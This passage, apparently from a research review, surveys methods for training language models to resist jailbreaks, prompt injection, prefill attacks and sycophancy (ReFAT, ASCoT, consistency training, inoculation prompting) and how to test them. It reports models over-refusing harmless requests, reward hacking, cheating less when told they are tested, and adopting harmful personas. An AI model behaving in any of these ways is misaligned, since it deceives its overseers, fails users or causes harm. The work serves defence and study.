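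However, every preferred answer in this training set was safe, and usually a refusal. A model could lower its attack success rate just by refusing more often, and more examples would strengthen that tendency whatever attacks they contained. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model fit this explanation. It became the safest of the four models, but after about 4,000 examples it refused more than 20% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable over the same range, so those models probably learned something about the attacks. With 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused 35% of the harmless requests in the main test and 70% in a harder one, while the larger Qwen model hardly changed.

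Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues nevertheless advise against mixing safe requests into the training data. This advice conflicts with the persuasion experiments described earlier, in which models trained only to resist became worse at accepting good corrections. A developer who follows it should at least stop training as soon as the model starts refusing more harmless requests.

### Recombining the tactics behind known attacks

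Dabas, Huynh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about variety in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026). They suspected that most new jailbreaks reuse old tactics in new combinations. For example, two attacks published months apart might both present a request as academic research and differ only in what else they include. If they are right, a model that has learned to handle these tactics, alone and together, should resist many attacks that nobody has invented yet.

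The researchers used language models to extract tactics, which they call skills, from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. According to the project's summary of *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, this produced 16,901 skills with a great deal of overlap. They compressed these with sparse dictionary learning, a method that looks for a small set of building blocks from which one can approximately rebuild everything else. If a list of numbers *s* represents a skill, the method finds building blocks *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on such that

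$$s \approx \sum_{j} w_j\, d_j$$

where most of the weights *w* are zero. The resulting dictionary has about 397 building blocks, each with a name and a description.

To test the idea, the researchers built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tried to use it to explain the skills in later attacks. On average, five to seven building blocks were enough to explain a later skill. As they added more attacks to the dictionary, its explanations improved and then levelled off, which suggests that newer attacks contained less and less that was new.

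This is good evidence that published attacks repeat themselves, but it has limits. The later attacks cover only about three months. Researchers read and build on one another's papers, so their attacks may overlap more than those of an attacker who doesn't publish. And a broad enough building block, such as "presents the request as legitimate", would describe almost any jailbreak without helping a model recognise the next one.

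The training results are therefore the more important test. The method, ASCoT, rewrites harmful requests with combinations of building blocks and trains the model on the results. Dabas and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, another small open model. Both became substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, while over-refusal stayed low. The trained open model also resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

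Covering more skills in training improved resistance in a way that adding more data alone did not. Training on single skills prepared a model for simple attacks, but resisting sophisticated attacks, which combine several skills, took training on deeper combinations.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Both studies trained Llama-3.1-8B and both tested it on unseen attacks, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation.

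The two studies may have varied different things. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues went from one attack style to twelve, whereas the dictionary contains hundreds of building blocks that can be combined in a huge number of ways. Twelve fixed templates may be too few for variety to have much effect. The number of styles is also a crude measure of variety. If Dabas and colleagues are right, a single style already contains several tactics, and two styles with different names may share most of theirs, so another style might add very few new tactics.

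In the Egida experiments, adding examples of one attack style also added a greater number of different dangerous requests, so some of the benefit of volume could come from the variety of requests. In a training set of fixed size, adding styles also leaves fewer examples of each, so less practice with each style may offset the benefit of covering more of them.

A third possibility is that the two kinds of training taught different things. If training mostly makes a model more likely to refuse, its effect should depend on the number of refusals in the training data and hardly at all on which attacks they are paired with. The choice of tactics should matter if training teaches the model to recognise them.

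One could settle this by training copies of a model on every pairing of, say, 10, 50 or 400 tactics with 2,000 or 20,000 examples, keeping the share of harmless requests the same. If variety matters only above some minimum amount of practice, 400 tactics should help only in the larger sets. Until someone does this, developers have good reason to cover many tactics, because neither study found that variety did harm and a program can easily generate the combinations.

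The human evidence doesn't favour either side. The successful debiasing courses used varied problems, but so did some of the failures.

### Training on the model's internal activity

Any list of attacks leaves some out. Another approach is to disturb the model's internal activity directly during training, as an attack would, instead of writing attack prompts. Psychologists have no equivalent method for training people.

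Yu and colleagues started from an earlier discovery about how models refuse. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The average activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones, and this difference, the refusal feature, largely controls whether the model refuses:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

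The researchers studied four very different kinds of jailbreak: strings of characters found by computer search, rewrites by another language model, prompts produced by a genetic algorithm, and templates written by people. All four pushed the activations roughly opposite to *r*, which made the model represent harmful requests as harmless. When the researchers reset this one feature to its normal value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

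This gave them a cheap substitute for a search through possible attacks. Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while part of its internal activity is missing. On a share of the harmful training prompts, it removes the refusal feature from the activations *h*:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot h)$$

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. The model then has to find other signs that the request is harmful. The feature shifts as the model learns, so the program recalculates it every four training steps. The training set also contained 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 harmless requests that look risky, all with helpful answers.

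The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The first four numeric columns give attack success rates, averaged across three judge models. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | Searched strings | Rewrites by a model | Genetic algorithm | Human templates | Harmless requests answered |
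|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, none | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 89.2% |
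| Gemma-7B, ordinary | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 88.7% |

In Mistral-7B, ordinary training and ReFAT left the model equally willing to answer the harmless requests, but far fewer attacks succeeded with ReFAT. The extra protection therefore didn't come from refusing everything that looked suspicious, at least on this test of 100 requests. In Mistral and Gemma, ordinary training worked well against human templates but poorly against searched strings, though neither kind of attack was in the training set. A developer who tested only on the human templates would have greatly overestimated how well ordinary training protects against new attacks.

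ReFAT's own test was also easier than a test on completely new attacks would be. The model never trained on these four kinds of jailbreak, but the researchers had studied the same four when they developed the method. An attack that doesn't affect the refusal feature might still succeed. ReFAT needs no list of attacks, but it does need a list of requests to calculate the feature. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failures in other languages and dialects arose because their list had too little linguistic variety, so ReFAT still has a coverage problem, though a milder one.

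*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) aims to avoid relying on a known direction. It starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, and extrapolates from them in many directions to simulate the states that successful attacks would produce. It then trains a separate mechanism to push such states back towards refusal while the model is running. This mechanism should leave the activations of harmless requests unchanged. Simulation and training alternate, like the search and the update in adversarial training. Across three models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. However, the six families are classic ones that many developers already defend against.

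### Testing for generalisation

"Unseen attack" can mean anything from a reworded training prompt to an attack that relies on a different weakness. A claim that a model's resistance generalises is only as strong as the difference between the training attacks and the test attacks. In ascending order of difficulty, the test could use:

1. new wordings of an attack from the training set
2. new attacks from the same family, such as a different role-play
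3. a family that the training set left out completely
4. a family left out completely, on new subjects and in a new format or language

Developers should reserve the word for results at the third level or above. To reach that level, they have to sort attacks by tactic, because names can be misleading. In Egida, one published attack method supplied two styles for the training half and another for the test half, so the separation was good but not perfect. Splitting attacks by a cut-off date, as in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, imitates the situation developers actually face and prevents anyone from choosing held-out attacks to make the result look better.

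The choice of held-out family can greatly change the outcome, so it is better to hold out each family in turn. For each family *f*, the developer needs three attack success rates: *A*₀ for the untrained model, *A*₁ for a model trained on every family, and *A*₂ for a model trained on every family except *f*. The share of the benefit that survives when *f* is missing from training is

$$T_f = \frac{A_0 - A_2}{A_0 - A_1}$$

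A value of 1 means that training on the other families protects the model just as well as training on *f* itself, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Here are some invented results:

| Family left out | Untrained | Trained on all families | Trained on the others | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 15% | 30% | 0.67 |
| False authority | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Instructions in web pages | 40% | 10% | 37% | 0.10 |

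The model copes fairly well with unfamiliar social pressure but has learned almost nothing about prompt injection from the other two families. Its average of about 0.5 would misleadingly suggest that it is moderately good at resisting new attacks. The developer should therefore publish the result for each family, because an attacker will look for the worst one.

Subject and attack style need the same treatment. Egida changed both together, which is a demanding test but can't show which change causes a failure. If a model resists a new style on familiar subjects but gives in on new subjects, it needs training requests on more varied subjects rather than more styles. Four test sets are enough to tell these cases apart: familiar subjects with familiar styles, familiar subjects with new styles, new subjects with familiar styles, and new subjects with new styles.

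A large number of prompts doesn't make up for a small number of families. Prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that attack success varied much more between styles than between subjects. If a test has *n* prompts in total, with *m* from each family, and the correlation between results in the same family is *ρ*, the test is worth only about

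$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With ten families of 100 prompts each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Twenty more families would improve the test far more than another 1,000 prompts from the same ten.

Each held-out family also needs its own harmless look-alikes so that the developer can check whether *d′* has risen for that family.

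A model doesn't remember a test, so a developer can use exactly the same prompts before and after training. Roozenbeek and colleagues gave human players different headlines before and after the game, and one set was more believable from the start. As a result, ratings of real headlines fell by 0.27 points in one group and rose by 0.32 in the other, more because of the headlines than the game. Developers must keep the test prompts out of the training set and must not use them to decide when to stop training or which version to keep. They should use a separate group of families for those decisions.

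### Evaluation awareness

Even a well-separated test may mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. People do this too, which is why Fong and colleagues and Sellier and colleagues disguised their tests. In models, the corresponding problem is evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines this as the ability to recognise when one is being tested. A model can express this recognition in its answer or reasoning, or the recognition can be visible only in the model's internal activity.

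Evaluation awareness has become common in leading models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model often recognised tests and sometimes told the testers so. According to system card highlights quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness in November 2026 than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. Mowshowitz adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it in its output.

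A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't harm the test if the model would have behaved the same way without it. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to identify the cases where awareness matters. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether the awareness had shaped a real choice. According to cheema, 43% of the audit conversations met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

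A simple experiment can measure whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of its behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work was done in a couple of days, its author calls it very tentative, and it tested cheating, not manipulation by a user. Still, it shows that a model's test results can come to depend on this cue between one release and the next.

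A developer can use the same method for manipulative prompts by running every held-out attack with and without a sentence stating that it is a test. A neutral sentence of the same length should serve as the control. If the attack success rate is 14% with the neutral sentence and 5% with the announcement, the model is more careful when it expects a test, and the 14% may itself be too low, because the model probably suspected a test in some of those cases as well. Suppose it did so in 40% of them, and that its rate in those cases was the same 5%. The rate *u* in the remaining cases then follows from

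$$0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times u = 14\%$$

which gives 20%. This is only a rough estimate, since the prompts that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways from those that don't, and a developer can't count unspoken suspicion without looking inside the model.

The effect could also be the opposite. A model that treats a dangerous request as an exercise may answer it because answering seems harmless, which would make the measured rate too high. The harmless look-alikes need the same check, because a model that treats them as a safety test may refuse them more often than it would if they came from a real user.

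Disguising the tests better helps, as it did with people. Famous benchmark prompts are easy to recognise, so the developer can add manipulation to ordinary conversations, with the users' permission. It also helps to write some tests after training, since the model can't have learned to recognise them. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built this way, and warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

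## Training a model to answer as if the manipulative text were absent

Consistency training teaches a model to resist manipulation using the model's own answers, whereas most other methods need someone to supply good ones. The developer gives the model a clean prompt, which contains only the request, and saves the answer. The developer then adds manipulative text to make a wrapped prompt and trains the model to respond as it did to the clean one. People can't easily respond as if they hadn't heard a manipulative remark, because they can't forget it on request.

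### Blinding

The nearest human practice is blinding, which keeps biasing information away from the person making a judgement. Noseworthy and colleagues (1994) measured its effect in *The Impact of Blinding on the Results of a Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Multiple Sclerosis Clinical Trial*. Two neurologists examined each patient, one who knew which treatment the patient was receiving and one who didn't. A treatment that included plasma exchange appeared to help patients in the unblinded neurologists' assessments, but not in the blinded neurologists' assessments.

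Blinding a neurologist to a patient's treatment protects that examination from bias, but the neurologist would be just as open to bias at the next one if someone mentioned the treatment. Consistency training tries to make a model behave as if it were blinded even when the prompt contains the biasing text. With either method, someone has to decide beforehand which information is irrelevant. A neurologist rating how well a patient walks doesn't need to know the treatment, but a doctor choosing the next dose does.

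### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method now known as BCT. Their target was a problem described earlier: a hint changes a model's answer, but the written reasoning doesn't mention it. BCT works as follows:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne". Save the whole response, including the reasoning that leads to Canberra.
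2. Make a wrapped prompt by adding a bias to the same question, such as "I think the answer is (A), but I'm curious what you think."
3. Fine-tune the model on the wrapped prompt paired with the saved response.
4. Repeat this for thousands of questions, choosing the suggested answer at random each time.

The random choice in the last step is important because if the user's suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests.

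The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}\big)$$

Here *y* is the model's response to the clean prompt, *y*ₜ is its *t*-th word or word fragment, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before that. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each part of *y* after reading the wrapped prompt. Computing the loss doesn't require the right answer, so a developer can use questions that are too hard for people to grade.

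Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, on 10,000 such examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. The only bias in training was a suggestion from the user. They tested the model on new sets of questions, with that bias and eight others. For most biases, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. A model that chooses that answer 10% of the time when asked normally and 33% when pushed scores 23. For the "Are you sure?" question and for answer order, the score is how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of extra training on its own responses, but with no bias in the prompts.

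| Bias in the prompt | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier example gives a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The model has to explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
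| Earlier bets look wise or foolish by their outcomes | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The answers change places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT cut the effect of a user's suggestion by 86% and the average effect of the other biases by 37%. The control cut that average by 12%, so some of the improvement came from the extra training alone. Still, few of the debiasing courses for people transferred as well to biases they had not covered. The transfer depended partly on training with 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion. With a single wording, the average reduction was only 20%.

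BCT's two weakest results suggest that the model learned to disregard certain kinds of added text, which is narrower than forming a stable view of each question. BCT had no more effect than the control on the model's sensitivity to the order of the answers, and reordering them adds no text to disregard. When the prompt contained a complete wrong argument, the model still tended to copy its steps. BCT also did not make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question.

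BCT reduced the errors that a human checker would find hardest to catch. On one set of questions, the share of responses that gave a biased but internally consistent argument for a wrong conclusion fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% after.

### Activation consistency training

BCT compares what the model writes. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares the model's activations as it reads the two prompts. The loss is

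$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|\Lambda|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{l\in\Lambda}\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the list of activations at position *t* in the text and layer *l*, *T* is the set of positions compared, and Λ is the set of layers. θ₀ stands for the model's original parameters, which stay fixed, and θ for the parameters in training. In words, the developer takes the difference between each pair of activations, squares it, adds up the squares, and averages the totals over all positions and layers. If a list had only two numbers, (2, 1) for the wrapped prompt and (1, 3) for the clean one, the squared distance would be 1² + 2² = 5. Training reduces this distance by moving the wrapped activations towards the clean ones.

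A wrapped prompt is longer than a clean one, so their positions don't all match, and ACT compares only the text that both prompts end with. If the user's remark about Sydney comes first, that shared text is the question and its options. When the researchers tried to match all positions, the model behaved erratically. ACT has little to compare when the manipulative text comes at the end, but it still reduced the success of such attacks.

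Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether the idea could work by replacing the wrapped activations with the clean ones while a small model, Gemma 2 2B, was running. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they replaced the activations in only one layer, it resisted 65% of the time. Training with ACT raised the figure from 49% to 64%, less than half the improvement from the first replacement. Developers can't use replacement in a finished product because it requires a clean version of every prompt.

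### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

The table shows how often five models avoided the wrong answer a user suggested. The last column gives results for ordinary fine-tuning on answers GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for the earlier BCT study.

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT | Preference optimisation | Older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
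| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Both forms of consistency training improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash started higher and gained 3 points from BCT, while its gain from ACT could be due to chance. BCT lowered accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion by at most about 1 point. Fine-tuning Gemini on the older answers lowered that accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. Consistency training avoids passing on an older model's weaknesses because the model learns from its own current answers. All the suggestions in this test were wrong, so the results don't show whether the models also became less willing to accept a right one.

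Irpan and colleagues trained each model only on harmful requests that it refused when asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. The test mixed jailbreaks from the training set with new ones, so the success rate for entirely new attacks is probably higher than 2.9%.

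BCT also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests, as the comparison of judgement and suspicion showed, but the increase varied between models. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. The model still answered 93.0% of harmless XSTest requests, the same share as before, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%.

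ACT and BCT seem to change the model in different ways. During BCT, the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, although the written answers became more alike. Using both methods together on Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone.

### Transfer between kinds of manipulation

If training against a user's wrong suggestion also helps with other biases, it might help with quite different attacks too. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained separate copies against sycophancy, jailbreaks and frustration, then tested each copy on all three problems and a fourth.

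Frustration here means the model writes as if distressed after a user has rejected its answers many times. Another model rates each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10, and the score is the average over 20 replies. The fourth problem is the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, and lets the model continue. Its score is how much the attack increases the share of harmful requests the model answers. The sycophancy score is the fraction of the original bias that remains. Lower scores are better in every column.

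| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 (see below) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training a model to resist jailbreaks more than halved its sycophancy, although the training included no sycophancy examples. Gautam and colleagues think training transfers when two problems call for the same correct response. In both a jailbreak and a sycophancy test, confident but misleading text pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and the right response is not to follow it. When two problems call for opposite responses, training on one should make the other worse. For example, a model that has learned to stay calm and keep helping a dissatisfied user might also keep helping someone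 who insists on a dangerous request.

The main text gives the rise in jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87 after frustration training as an example of this. But the appendix gives the same two figures as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused*, which would make the change a large improvement. The appendix is probably right, because it discusses these figures alongside the refusal rates of several other versions of the model. Until the researchers correct one of the passages, this result shouldn't count as evidence that frustration training makes jailbreaks easier.

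Another test in the appendix gives better evidence of harmful transfer. The researchers added facts about a notorious person, such as Genghis Khan, after a question and scored how well the answer reflected acceptable human values, from 0 to 100. Frustration training lowered the average from 77.8 to 48.0. Ordinary instruction training lowered it to 67.8, which could account for about a third of the fall. When the facts came before the question, frustration training raised the score from 52.6 to 62.5, so testing only one order would have misled a developer about the other.

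The rest of the table doesn't fit the explanation neatly either. Jailbreak training left jailbreak success on ClearHarm almost unchanged, so better jailbreak resistance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues got much better results from BCT on the same model. The difference may be because Gautam and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, on examples built from 164 requests.

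The copies in the table also differ in training method. The one trained against sycophancy used MLPCT, a relative of ACT that matches activity within one part of each layer, and the other two used BCT. The rise in frustration after sycophancy training may therefore come from the method. When the researchers used MLPCT against frustration itself, the frustration score rose to 5.87, almost the same as the 5.91 in the table.

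All of these transfer results come from a single model. A stronger experiment would use one method for every kind of training, include a copy of the model given ordinary extra training as a control, and cover several model families. This would test the idea of a shared correct response. If the idea is right, training a model to ignore a user's confidence, for instance, should help it resist false claims of authority but make it worse at accepting valid corrections.

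### When the clean answer is wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat the answers it gives when the manipulative text is absent, including the bad ones. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how much this matters by training models to misbehave and then applying seven kinds of consistency training, including ACT and BCT. The full study covered 108 of these models.

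The results depended on which flaw the model had. Some models had learned reward hacking, or passing a test without doing the task, for example by writing code that works only on the test case in the prompt. ACT reduced this behaviour by 55.2 percentage points on average and BCT by 48.5. But in models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT increase was not statistically significant.

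Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier success against sycophancy partly to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy. The flawed models often produced sycophantic text even in reply to clean prompts, and consistency training reinforced it. Africa and Mani also suggest that reward hacking takes many forms and is easily disrupted, while agreeing with the user is one simple behavior that persists when the prompt changes.

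The danger seems smaller for models that already have good general training. Averaged across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and hardly changed in those with it. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. These flaws were artificial, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often it happens in released models.

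Filtering the clean answers helps. Irpan and colleagues, for example, used only requests that the model had refused. For factual questions, though, filtering requires checking the answers, which gives up part of the benefit of not needing an answer key.

A perfectly consistent model, whose answers don't change with its users' suggestions, may do worse than one that follows them. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own, and its users suggest the right answer to 90 of them. Always following the suggestions would raise its score from 70 to 90. Consistency keeps the model's own answers unchanged, so it is most useful where the model's judgement is better than the user's.

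### When the added text matters

A model can also learn to ignore too much. After BCT, the accuracy of Chua and colleagues' model fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that asked it to repeat a user's mistakes exactly. Following the user was correct on these tasks, as it was for people in the experiment with misleading instructions described earlier.

In a broader example, Gautam and colleagues gave a Gemma model up to 32 biographical facts, each harmless on its own, about one of 44 real or fictional people. Given all 32 facts, the untrained model spoke as the person more than 90% of the time, and for the harmful figures its answers to questions about power became alarming. BCT on facts about Hitler stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 identities, including Marie Curie and Shakespeare, whom the untrained model had usually played without harm. Training on Gandhi instead of Hitler had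 the same effect, so the model had learned not to take on any identity from biographical facts.

This result would suit a bank's assistant but not a history teacher who wants pupils to interview a simulated Curie. The experiment didn't test explicit requests for role-play, so the model might still have agreed to those.

The obvious remedy is to include examples in which the added text should change the answer, such as valid corrections. Consistency training trains the model to disregard added text, so the developer has to get the answers for these examples from another source. The persuasion-balanced training described earlier did this by scoring replies for correctness.

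### Manipulation that can't be separated from the request

Some manipulation can't be removed from a prompt. Every multiple-choice question lists its answers in some order, so a developer can't remove the order to see how the model would have answered without it. Jailbreaks can be just as hard to remove. A request for a realistic story about a crime might be a disguised request for instructions or a real request for fiction, and deleting the story changes what the user asked for. This training often suits prompt injection better, because a developer can remove the hidden instruction from a web page without changing the rest of the page or the user's task.

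The choice of method can matter for reducing frustration, which builds up over a conversation instead of coming from a single passage. ACT and two similar methods compare the model's activations on matching text, but most of a long argument has no match in the opening request. After 20 rejections on everyday tasks, 62.4% of the untrained model's replies were highly frustrated. The three activation methods raised this to between 84.8% and 89.6%. BCT reduced it to zero, because it needs only a calm reply as its target and doesn't have to match the conversation word by word.

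Activation matching fails against prefill attacks because the attacker's words come after the prompt, at the start of the model's reply. The model processes text from left to right, so later words can't affect its activations on the prompt. Those activations are identical with and without the attack, which leaves no difference for training to correct. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT eliminated the extra harmful compliance caused by 50 such attacks on both models they tested. BCT is therefore the better starting point for manipulation in long conversations or in the reply itself.

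### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a developer who has to train on flawed examples adds an instruction to produce the flaw, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This is meant to keep the model from learning the flaw as its normal behaviour. The method has little in common with psychological inoculation besides the name.

*Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, gives an example in which a model must write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor. The prompt shows one test, with input 10 and correct output 2, and the flawed solution returns 2 for every input. Training on many such solutions teaches a model to cheat. The researchers added an instruction to the prompt that the code should work only on the test shown and fail on everything else. The flawed solution then does what the prompt asks, so training on it does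 less to teach the model to cheat when the instruction is absent. Models trained with the instruction wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than models trained on the same solutions without it.

The method also reduced sycophancy in a small Gemma model. In every training example, a user gave a correct solution to a maths problem and the reply praised the user. Training on these examples taught the model to agree with wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this effect. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, so a developer needs to test several wordings. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training, which was a useful guide in four of the five cases they checked.

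Consistency training such as BCT teaches a model to behave the same way with and without some added text, whereas inoculation prompting makes the behaviour depend on that text. The unwanted behaviour may therefore return when a later prompt resembles that text.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that this happens. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The misalignment is conditional if this wider bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer some questions as Hitler would, with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.

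With no system prompt, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. When the training prompt was restored, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler almost every time. A system prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the identity back in a substantial share of replies, so a developer who added it as a safeguard could have triggered the behavior. A second inoculation prompt, worded differently, was much safer because only close variants of it brought the identity back.

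Training a model on its own outputs can reduce the problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. With that prompt in place again, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also stopped prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning from causing any misalignment. Results varied between models, however, and the approach did little for Qwen3-32B.

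Consistency training can repair some of this damage. Gautam and colleagues took three models that had learned harmful advice about extreme sports under an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well without the prompt, but with it, between 28.9% and 40.4% of their answers were misaligned. The researchers collected up to 200 answers that each model gave without the prompt, then used BCT to train it to give the same answers with the prompt. Misalignment fell to nearly zero with the original prompt and was at most 3% with paraphrases of it. An equal amount of ordinary instruction training helped much less.

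The repair was less complete for models trained on bad medical or financial advice, which still gave some misaligned answers when given a general instruction to be malicious. A developer who uses inoculation prompting should therefore test the model with the training instruction, with reworded and opposite versions of it, and with the system prompts that customers are likely to write.

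## Keeping resistance after training, and safeguards outside the model

A model that passes every test after training can later become easier to manipulate. A customer may fine-tune it for another purpose, or attackers may find a weakness that the training didn't cover. People also face changing attacks, and they forget what they learned.

### How inoculation fades in people

*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) reports experiments in which people played either Bad News or Tetris and then rated headlines. In the first experiment, the researchers tested 151 participants at regular intervals, and the effect of Bad News on ratings of false headlines stayed stable for at least three months. In the second, 194 participants had no regular tests, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after two months. The repeated tests may have worked as reminders,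 but this comparison is between two separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups.

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) reported five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in total. They inoculated people with a text about climate change, the Bad News game or a short video about manipulative emotional language. Some people received a booster eight or nine days later. The table gives the effect in standard deviations, compared with people who were not inoculated.

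| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
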